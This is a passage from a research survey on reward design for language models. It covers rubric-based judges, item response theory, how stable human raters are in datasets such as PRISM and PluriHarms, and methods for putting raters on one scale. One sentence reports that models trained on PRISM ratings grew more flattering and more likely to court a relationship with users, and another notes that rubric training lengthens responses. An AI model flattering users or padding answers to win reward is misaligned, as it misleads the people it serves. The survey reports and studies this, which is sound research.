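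Clipping in this way raised the share of correct rankings from 75.30% to 77.22%. Replacing Mistral-7B with a 27-billion-parameter judge, without clipping, raised it to 84.89%, a gain about five times as large. Reducing Mistral's scores to yes or no cut the share to 31.41%, largely because many responses then tied. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) likewise describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse.

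Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B to write, with three runs for each reward. On a benchmark scored from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3. Training on the raw scores raised this to 45.8, on probabilities to 48.5 and on clipped scores to 52.2.

The ranking tests isolate errors in the judge's scores. The correct ranking counts how many criteria each response meets, so neither the points nor the decision to add them can be wrong. The team also found that using the dataset's official weights instead of equal ones lowered the share of correct rankings in four of ten settings. This is weak evidence about the choice of points, because equal weights should do better when the correct ranking counts every criterion equally.

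### Item response theory in place of fixed points

Exam designers have long used item response theory to estimate a student's ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers, and related models adjust for differences between human raters. Yazdani and colleagues apply the theory to rubrics, treating each criterion as an exam question and the quality of the response as the student's ability. The probability that a response of quality z meets criterion j is

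P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and a high discrimination makes that chance rise steeply with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on a response, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around 0.

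Suppose three criteria have equal points, a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. One response meets only the easiest criterion and another meets only the hardest. A weighted sum gives both 0.33. With a normal curve, their estimated qualities are about −0.34 and −0.25, so the second response gets the higher reward. With a logistic curve, they would tie again because the discriminations are equal. The rewards therefore depend on the choice of curve, as Bradley-Terry scores do.

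Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. On average, it met 73.4% of the criteria when trained on summed points and 75.1% when trained on estimated quality. The version trained on estimated quality also earned a larger share of the points, 75.5% against 73.8%, even though the other version was trained directly on points. Two other models showed almost no difference between the methods (−0.2 and +0.1 percentage points). They trained each model only once with each method, so even the gain of 1.7 percentage points could be partly due to chance.

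Both methods used the same judge, so a difference between judges can't explain the improvement, but the methods differed in both their points and their aggregation rule. One variant helps separate these two effects by keeping the new rule but fixing every discrimination at 1 and estimating each criterion's difficulty from the share of responses that met it. This variant met 73.4% to 73.6% of the criteria, about the same as summed points. The new rule alone therefore brought almost no improvement, and the gain came from predicting each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text.

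A more dependable benefit may be that the method reduces judging time. It can select the criteria that would be most informative about the current responses and limit judging to those. With half the criteria, the model's scores stayed within 0.1 points of those obtained by judging every criterion and summing the points, and each training step on the medical and scientific prompts took about a quarter less time.

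When Yazdani and colleagues corrupted the verdicts on some of the criteria, estimated quality stayed closer to the training signal from clean verdicts than a simple count of met criteria did. The simple count did better when errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge was lenient towards long responses. This leniency matters in practice because training on rubrics tends to lengthen responses.

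Item response theory doesn't prevent compensation either. Meeting one more criterion always raises the estimated quality, so easy additions still increase the reward. The theory also assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, and it weights each verdict by how much that verdict reveals about the quality. Whether a response mentions a drug allergy may reveal little about how good the response is in other respects, so the criterion would get low discrimination and have little influence on the reward, even if missing the allergy could kill the patient.

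## Whether one rater gives stable answers

Preference labels, objective weights and rubric points all come from someone's judgement, which designers usually record once. This is enough only if the rater would give the same answer again. A rater might judge the same item differently a week later or when it is reworded, or might state priorities that their own ratings don't follow. Researchers test for these problems by repeating items, rewording them, and comparing raters' stated priorities with their ratings.

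### Constructed preferences

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no existing ranking to report, and instead construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A different question can therefore produce a different preference.

The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another gives a 10% chance of $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Given such a pair, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. One explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price, because both are amounts of money, and on the chance of winning when they choose.

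Collecting more answers would not remove this kind of reversal, because the rater would keep choosing the safer bet while putting a higher price on the riskier one. A reward model trained on choices and another trained on prices could therefore rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders, however much data each had.

Some answers may not reflect any preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers, which he called non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF researchers have worked hard on combining raters' answers without first checking whether those answers express preferences. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences between clearly good and clearly bad responses, but they are concerned about judgements of harm,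 political neutrality or controversial advice. A rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from, but a single recorded answer doesn't show whether the preference is firm, weak or absent.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Much of the evidence about people who rate language models comes from PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held several conversations with language models. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant never saw. The conversation continued with the top-rated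 model, and the participant rated two more answers at every turn. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations.

Some participants in PRISM sent the same message more than once, although the study was not a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that one person gave for nearly identical prompts. They compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for identical prompts, and with a threshold of 0.9 they found 683 pairs. In 136 of these (20%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

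The 20% doesn't measure how often raters changed their minds, because of the 136 pairs with large gaps, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. A rater who gives 40 to one answer and 80 to a different answer to the same question may be stable. A second count in the paper has the same problem. It finds gaps of at least 15 points, the same threshold, in 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs. PRISM's opening turns alone contain at least 40,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt, so many of these gaps may reflect differences in quality.

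When the model had to match as well as the prompt and response, 44 cases remained. These are true repeats, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their large gaps, so they show that big changes happen but not how often.

The team then classified the 44 cases by judgement. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria would favour different ratings, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to mistakes in doing the task, and one to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could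 see as balanced or as evasive. In a third case, the model only repeated the user's message, and the participant rated it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that their categories capture something real. However, one of their reasons for choosing that category was the lack of any basis for a preference, so their method largely guarantees the match. The "Hello" ratings also have a milder reading. A rater might give a greeting 100 on one occasion because nothing is wrong with it and 50 on another because nothing about it is special. That rater has a view of the greeting but no settled way of putting it on the slider, which makes the ratings just as bad for training.

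### Changing the wording

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings, of which 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points.

A threshold of 0.7 lets in pairs of prompts that differ in substance. One researcher therefore compared the wording within each pair. The researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four, for example because it concerned younger children. In 106 of the 240 large gaps, the rater had given a higher score to the prompt the researcher judged more harmful. Counting these gaps as inconsistent makes the 36% too high.

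The three equivalent pairs are a better test:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Overall, 71% of the ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one version of the reactor prompt and 0 to the other.

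Large gaps are about equally common in the two technical subjects, but they would cause different problems in training. For the app, changes in individual ratings nearly cancelled out, so a large panel would reach about the same average with either wording. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, and adding more raters would not correct that. Part of the shift may be reasonable, since one version is a request for a rapid rise in reactivity and the other is a request for more power.

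The comparison also has no baseline. Some raters would probably have changed their scores even if they had seen the same wording twice, and PluriHarms cannot show how many. A cleaner test would repeat some prompts word for word, reword others, and compare the score changes between the two groups.

### Removing inconsistent raters

To see whether unstable raters affect the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. The score is the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance of the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's.

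The team then simulated panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their breakdown, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half.

The average ratings of the two halves differ by more than 13 points. The paper describes this as the shift the filter causes, but because the halves are the same size, removing one would move the overall average by about half as much.

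A larger problem is that the inconsistency score compares a rater's answers to different prompts within a theme, rather than repeated answers to the same prompt. These prompts vary in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones can get a worse score than one who calls the whole theme harmful. The filter may therefore select strict raters directly, which would explain why the remaining ratings are stricter. The flipped labels show that the result depends on which raters are included, but they are weaker evidence that unreliable raters caused the difference.

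Defenders of current practice can reply that richer noise models would absorb these effects, for example a Bradley-Terry model with a noise parameter for each rater and item. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the remedies differ, because an answer with no preference behind it should be discarded, while one that depends on wording calls for a better question. They add that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, whereas ordinary noise favours neither leniency nor severity. The second point is not decisive, because a model can also include a term for each rater's leniency. But with one answer per item, no model can distinguish a slip from a minority view that the rater would repeat every time.

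Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies, in which case clearer instructions and better screening would solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content. But inattention could still be a cause, since people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a political question. The rating of 47 for a response that only echoed the user looks careless. Testing this explanation properly requires planned repeats and a record of how long people took.

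### Repeated decisions about kidneys

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had a short profile. In the larger of two studies, it covered the years of life the patient would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, and obesity. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 decisions each over two weeks.

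The researchers repeated six of the decisions in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. They shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that people would be less likely to recognise a case. They analysed data from participants who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

They measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a case that matched that person's more common answer. The lowest possible value is therefore 50%. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% for three easy cases, on which almost everyone agreed. For three cases that divided the participants, it was 86% to 88%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six cases.

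These figures make people look more stable than they would in a survey that asked each question twice. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability p will answer differently on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over participants, allowing for how much they varied, about 20% of answers to the divisive cases would change between the first time a researcher asked and the second.

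Boerstler and colleagues looked for the causes:

- Haste did not explain the changes. Keeping only decisions that took at least nine seconds left average stability at 92%, compared with 93% for all decisions. On the divisive cases, people took longer when they gave their less common answer, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. Misclicks are also unlikely, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back less than 2% of the time.
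- The number of differences between the patients did not explain them either. In one of the easy cases the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the divisive cases, and stability was still 99%.
- Close calls did predict changes. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices with the Bradley-Terry model and used them to score both patients. Among the divisive cases, stability rose with the difference between the scores, with a correlation of 0.43.

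The link with close calls is partly circular, because the choices used to fit the weights included the repeated cases. Someone who kept switching between two patients would get weights that put those patients close together. A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided this by fitting the weights only to the decisions that weren't repeated, and people still changed their answers more on close calls. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions and changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

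This moderately supports the Bradley-Terry model, which relies on people making more errors on close calls. It is less favorable for cutting-plane methods, because most of their queries are close calls.

The weights themselves may also change. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate predictive model on each session and compared the models' choices for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. Having only 60 answers per session explains some of the disagreement between models of the same person, but not all of it, since models trained on a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed 89% of the time.

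Keswani and colleagues tried to find out whether such changes are noise or real moral change. Some participants relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what they thought. A designer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Other participants kept changing the importance they gave to each feature, and a model trained on one session usually predicted their later answers less and less accurately. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

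Knowing how stable a person's answers are may not help much with predicting them. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of each participant's consistency to models trained on kidney decisions from the same research group at Duke University. Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points.

All of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might give more stable answers, or might find the decisions harder.

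### PRISM participants two years later

Two weeks is short compared with the time a trained model stays in use. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had also learned a separate adjustment for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

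People preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the ordinary model and to the one with the written description, so the old ratings still contained useful information about what people liked. But the model adapted to each individual was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

The personal model may have led only narrowly because people's tastes changed over the two years, or because they never differed much from person to person. The original study's roughly 45 ratings per person may also have been too few to learn from. The experiment compares models, so it cannot separate these explanations.

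The models trained on PRISM ratings also became wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, and Kirk and colleagues worry about the longer-term effects. So a rater could be consistent from one short session to the next and still reward something they would not want on reflection.

Simulating the participants did not solve the problem of stability. When GPT-4o played each participant, it ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but it matched their individual judgements far less well than they matched their own when asked again.

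### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Before their conversations, PRISM participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how important it was that a model be factual, safe, creative and so on. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared those answers with how 1,396 of the participants later rated 29,347 responses.

They first converted each person's slider values to relative priorities by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. They chose a measurable text feature for each of seven attributes. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and phrases expressing caution for "safe". They then tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also gave more weight to its feature when comparing responses to the same prompt.

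On average, the priorities set on the sliders hardly predicted how much each feature affected the ratings. A priority one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of the feature (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). A response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher, although none of the sliders covered length.

The text features were poor measures of the attributes, so we can't conclude that people don't know what they want. Participants judged responses with more numbers and names to be hardly any more factual, and cautious phrases had almost no connection with perceived safety.

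Chen and colleagues therefore tried a different measure, averaging other participants' judgements of how factual, safe or creative each model's responses were. Priorities and ratings matched better with this measure. People who cared more about creativity, for instance, tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. The average association was 0.93 rating points with this measure alone and 0.85 when the analysis also included the text features and a third measure.

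General quality could produce such a link, because people mostly found the same models factual, helpful and creative. Two checks suggest that this is not the full explanation. Pairing each priority with the wrong attribute gave an average link of −0.06, and removing the models' general quality left a link of 0.29. The size of the effect is uncertain, since repeating the whole procedure on resampled participants gave a range from 0.15 to 1.13. The perceptions also describe models rather than single responses, and averaging over many people makes them more reliable than the text features, which may account for some of the improvement.

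People's specific requests predicted how much they valued length, but the relative priorities from the sliders did not. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests made before the conversation in question.

Inferring each person's weights from their ratings didn't work well either. Statistical models indicated that people differ in how much they value length. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. The typical participant had six conversations, and simulations showed that so little data would give unreliable estimates even if people's weights were stable.

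Personal information therefore added little to predictions. A model trained on everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of unseen responses. Adding the raters' stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

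### Asking people for weights directly

People's importance ratings on PRISM's sliders are a poor basis for setting objective weights, such as those on accuracy, safety and brevity. The average rating was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for good writing, so most people called all three very important and gave little indication of how much of one they would give up for another. The statements on the sliders also didn't specify amounts, a weakness shared with the analytic hierarchy process.

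A person's priority, even if sincere and stable, applies to the attribute as they understand it. If someone gives factuality a weight of 0.4 but the reward counts numbers and names, the weight is applied to a count they never endorsed. The designer needs to either measure factuality in a way that matches what people perceive, or ask people about what the reward will count. Chen and colleagues favour asking directly about observable properties, such as length, and then testing the answers against choices the person makes later. Such questions can include amounts, such as whether one more correct fact would be worth another 100 words.

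Important questions, especially close ones, also need repeating on different days. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a close question 86% of the time, as in the kidney study. Asking three times and taking the majority raises that to about 95%, if the answers are independent. A model that learns from the answers should still receive all three, because a split suggests that the person is close to indifferent.

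## Putting different raters on one scale

Two raters can each be consistent and still score the same response differently. A designer who averages their scores, or trains one reward model on both, assumes that a 70 from one means the same as a 70 from the other. Several methods correct for these differences, but the right one depends on why the raters disagree.

### Numbers, readings and values

Suppose a chatbot refuses to suggest a drug dose and tells the user to call a pharmacist. One rater gives this reply 40 and another gives it 80. They may like it equally but use the numbers differently, because the first rater rarely goes above 50. They may have read the question differently, with one scoring helpfulness and the other safety. Or they may agree about the question and the numbers, but the second rater cares more about caution.

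*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises the four steps of answering a survey question described in *The Psychology of Survey Response*, a 2000 book by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement and maps it to the scale. Differences in how raters read the question arise at the first step, differences in their values mainly at the third, and differences in how they use the numbers at the fourth.

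Rescaling helps only when raters use the numbers differently. If they interpret the question differently, the designer needs to ask a clearer one, and if their values differ, the designer has to decide whose to follow. The designer can't tell from the scores of 40 and 80 which of these problems they have.

### Agreement on order and on scores

Suppose one rater scores five responses 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and another scores the same five 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The raters agree on the order, and their scores have a correlation of 1, but the second rater's scores are always 40 points higher.

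Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For interval scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two ratings of the same item differ as much as two ratings picked at random. Here the observed disagreement is 40², or 1,600, and the expected disagreement is about 1,333, so alpha is −0.2.

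The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The absolute-agreement version includes differences between raters in the total variance, while the consistency version leaves out any constant difference between raters. In the example, the estimated variance is 250 between items, 800 between raters and 0 for everything else. The intraclass correlation is 250/1,050, or 0.24, for absolute agreement and 1 for consistency.

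If both raters score every response, the constant gap between them is harmless because it raises every average equally. But if only one rater scores each response, the first rater's favourite and the second rater's least favourite both get 50, and a reward model trained on these scores partly learns which rater scored each response.

### Standardising and anchoring

The simplest correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Both sets of five scores then become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. GRPO does the same to the rewards for a single prompt.

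Standardising assumes that all raters saw equally good and equally varied responses. If one rater happened to get five poor responses, the low scores were correct and standardising erases a real difference. It also exaggerates the small differences between scores from a rater who thought the responses were about equally good.

Anchors avoid this problem by giving everyone something in common to rate. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed asking survey respondents to rate hypothetical people on the same scale they use for themselves. Bauhoff's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives examples from a health survey about mobility, in which Paul runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer, while Mary jogs 4 km twice a week. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two people rate Mary differently, they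 are probably using the scale differently. The researcher can then replace each person's self-rating with its position relative to their ratings of Paul and Mary.

For language models, the anchors could be two fixed responses, one poor and one good. Suppose one rater scores the poor response 15, the good one 45, and a new response 35, while a second rater scores them 55, 85, and 75. Both raters place the new response two thirds of the way from the poor anchor to the good one.

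Correcting ratings with anchors works only if raters see the same quality in the anchors and rate them the same way they rate everything else. If an anchor is a cautious refusal, people who value caution will rate it higher, and the correction will wrongly treat this difference in values as a difference in scale use. Anchors with a checkable answer are safer. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, and found substantial differences in how people used the scale. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) similarly use shared yes-or-no criteria to put scores from separate search queries on one scale.

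People may also space the points on a scale unevenly. In experiments for *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), most people used scales linearly or nearly so, and standard social and demographic variables explained less than 6% of the differences between them. The paper then re-examined more than 40,000 estimates from economics papers on wellbeing and found that mild unevenness rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative. But it made the relative sizes of effects unreliable, which matters for reward functions because they depend on relative sizes too.

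### Rater severity in Rasch models

Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimate how strict each rater is at the same time as they estimate the items' scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to a dataset of social-media comments. Raters answer ten questions about each comment, such as whether it is insulting or calls for violence, mostly on five-level scales. The model is

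log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses level k, and θ is how hateful the comment is. The other terms make a high answer less likely: δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for level k. A severe rater, in this usage, needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

Suppose θ is 1, and δ and τₖ are 0. A rater with a severity of −1 is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely to choose the higher of two neighbouring levels as the lower, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to choose either. The model estimates severity from comments that several raters have judged, so it does not automatically assign a high severity to a rater who saw only mild comments.

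The basic model subtracts a single number for each rater, which corrects for raters who score consistently high or low but not for those who use a wide or narrow range of scores. It also assumes that each rater's severity stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may change during an assessment and that the items they have just seen may influence them.

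Sachdeva and Boudol compared a scale built from nine language models' ratings with one built from 11,143 people's ratings. Comments fell in much the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much more spread out on the models' scale.

When Sachdeva and Boudol placed the nine models on the human scale, all of them called comments hateful more readily than the median person. But one severity number per model could not account for how the models differed from people. The models were generally less willing to endorse the three most extreme questions than their overall severity predicted, and all were more willing than predicted to apply the general label "hate speech". The largest disagreements suggest that the models read the extreme questions more literally than people do, a difference that rescaling the scores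 would hide but not remove.

High agreement can also hide a badly designed scale, because raters who all misuse the levels in the same way still agree with one another. The thresholds should rise with each level, since "strongly agree" should require more than "agree". For the question about violence, the models' thresholds were out of order, which in a Rasch model means that at least one level is never the most likely answer. Krippendorff's alpha for that question was still 0.758.

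### Partial pooling in PEBS

A separate correction for each rater is unreliable when the rater has given only a few ratings, while a common correction ignores differences between raters. Partial pooling is a compromise. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to PRISM's 100-point slider ratings. The method has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a line that predicts their scores from the model's rewards: score = slope × reward + offset.
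3. Estimate how much the true slopes and offsets vary between raters, by taking the variance of the fitted values and subtracting the part that chance would produce.
4. Move each rater's slope and offset towards the average. The weight on the rater's own value is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the variance due to chance in that rater's estimate.

Raj estimates that offsets in PRISM have a true variance of about 116 and that a single rating has an error variance of about 552, so V for the offset is 552/n after n ratings. The method keeps 56% of a rater's own offset after six ratings and 90% after 45. If a rater's six ratings average 20 points above the common line, the method raises that rater's predicted scores by about 11 points.

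The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical size of error in slider points, when predicting ratings that Raj had held out from 1,394 people:

| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one line shared by all raters, but fitting a separate line for each rater achieved most of that reduction. Adjusting only the offsets cut the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes cut it by 0.74%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing how generous each rater is. Adjusting the offsets helps even when the rewards contain no information, because a rater's offset can be estimated from their average score alone.

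In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%, while a competing method that groups similar raters achieved 8.13%. Partial pooling also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It did worse than the common line with about three ratings per person, and better only from five ratings onwards. It moves estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, which Raj warns could blur the views of under-represented groups. Demographic corrections would be a poor substitute, because of six characteristics, including age, region and politics, only gender had a detectable link with offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

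These adjustments cannot improve how well the reward model orders pairs of responses. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 2, a slope of 10 and an offset of 40 turn them into scores of 50 and 60. Any positive slope keeps the responses in the same order, even if that order is wrong. The model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly with both the common line and partial pooling.

The correction does change the gaps between scores, which affect the Bradley-Terry loss. On held-out pairs, that loss fell by 5.7% on average, although the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because offsets cancel in the usual formula for that loss, so only a change in slope could affect it.

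The method failed badly on some base models in a different kind of test. The HelpSteer2 dataset does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. For reward models trained to predict coherence, partial pooling cut the error on coherence by 42% when the base model was Phi-3-medium-14B, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for a fourth model was inconclusive. The two models with increased error had predicted almost the same coherence for every response, and adjusting the slope or offset of those predictions can't recover the missing differences. Raj reports this as a pattern and does not claim to have proven that it caused the failures.

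These failures involved attributes, not people with different habits, so they are weak evidence about PRISM, where partial pooling helped with all three reward models that Raj tried. But they do show that adding the correction to a new reward model without testing it is unsafe. Coarse ratings are another limit. On a dataset with five-level preferences, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

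### When scores cannot settle the choice

Even with plenty of ratings, a designer who combines several people's scores has to make an assumption that the scores can't test. Suppose three raters score responses x and y, and the designer either adds the raw scores or first rescales each rater's scores so that their lowest is 0 and their highest is 1:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
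| x, raw score | 90 | 50 | 50 | 190 |
| y, raw score | 50 | 60 | 60 | 170 |
| x, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The raw totals favour x because A prefers it by 40 points, while B and C each prefer y by only 10. Adding the raw scores assumes that a point means the same from all three raters. Rescaling assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone. With two options, this amounts to a majority vote, so y wins. If A's points can differ in value from B's and C's, x should win when one of A's points is worth more than half of one of theirs.

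We can't tell from the scores whether A cares four times as much as B or cares equally and uses larger numbers. Anchors would help rule out a general habit of using large numbers, but three people can agree on how good a response is without caring about it equally. If all three instead stated how much they would pay to get the better response, their answers would share a unit, but a dollar usually matters more to a poor rater than to a rich one.

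Pairwise choices are no better for putting raters on one scale. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) adds a factor to the comparison model for how closely each rater's choices follow the reward, but a rater with a high factor may have strong preferences or just be careful.

Designers can make this assumption without noticing. According to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), many major open RLHF projects ask raters how much better one response is, reduce the answers to two or three values, and then, in effect, average them. In the example, this procedure would rank y first.

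### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify training a language model on the sum of its users' utilities. The argument assumes that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes that society's preferences treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities.

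The indifference condition means social utility can depend only on individual utilities. Each person's utility for a coin flip between two outcomes is the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and the same must be true of social utility. The rule that turns individual utilities into social utility therefore has to preserve averages, and only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, does this. If the rule also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

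The unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary, and multiplying one person's utilities by ten may change which response has the highest sum. Harsanyi's theorem is a reason to add utilities that are already comparable, but it doesn't provide a way to compare them.

Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. Harsanyi answered that we make such comparisons all the time by imagining ourselves in someone else's position. Few people would deny, for example, that a migraine is worse for one person than a dull film is for another. This answer is convincing when circumstances differ greatly, but it helps little when two raters disagree about a chatbot's tone.

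Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from gambles describe choices under risk. Two people might benefit equally from an outcome and still have different utilities for it because one is more cautious. The sum of these utilities therefore may not measure total wellbeing, even if everyone's numbers share a unit.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to society. If two people equally need the only available kidney, the expected sum is the same whether one of them is simply given it or a coin toss decides, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer.

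Rescaling each rater's scores to the range from 0 to 1 still compares people, because it gives someone whose worst option is a feeble joke the same influence as someone whose worst option is dangerous medical advice. A designer can defend this on the grounds that it is fair to give each person an equal say, but the rescaled scores don't measure how much each person cares.

### Raters as evidence and as authority

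The principle a designer needs depends on why the raters' judgements should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence or hold authority. Evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, so there are four cases:

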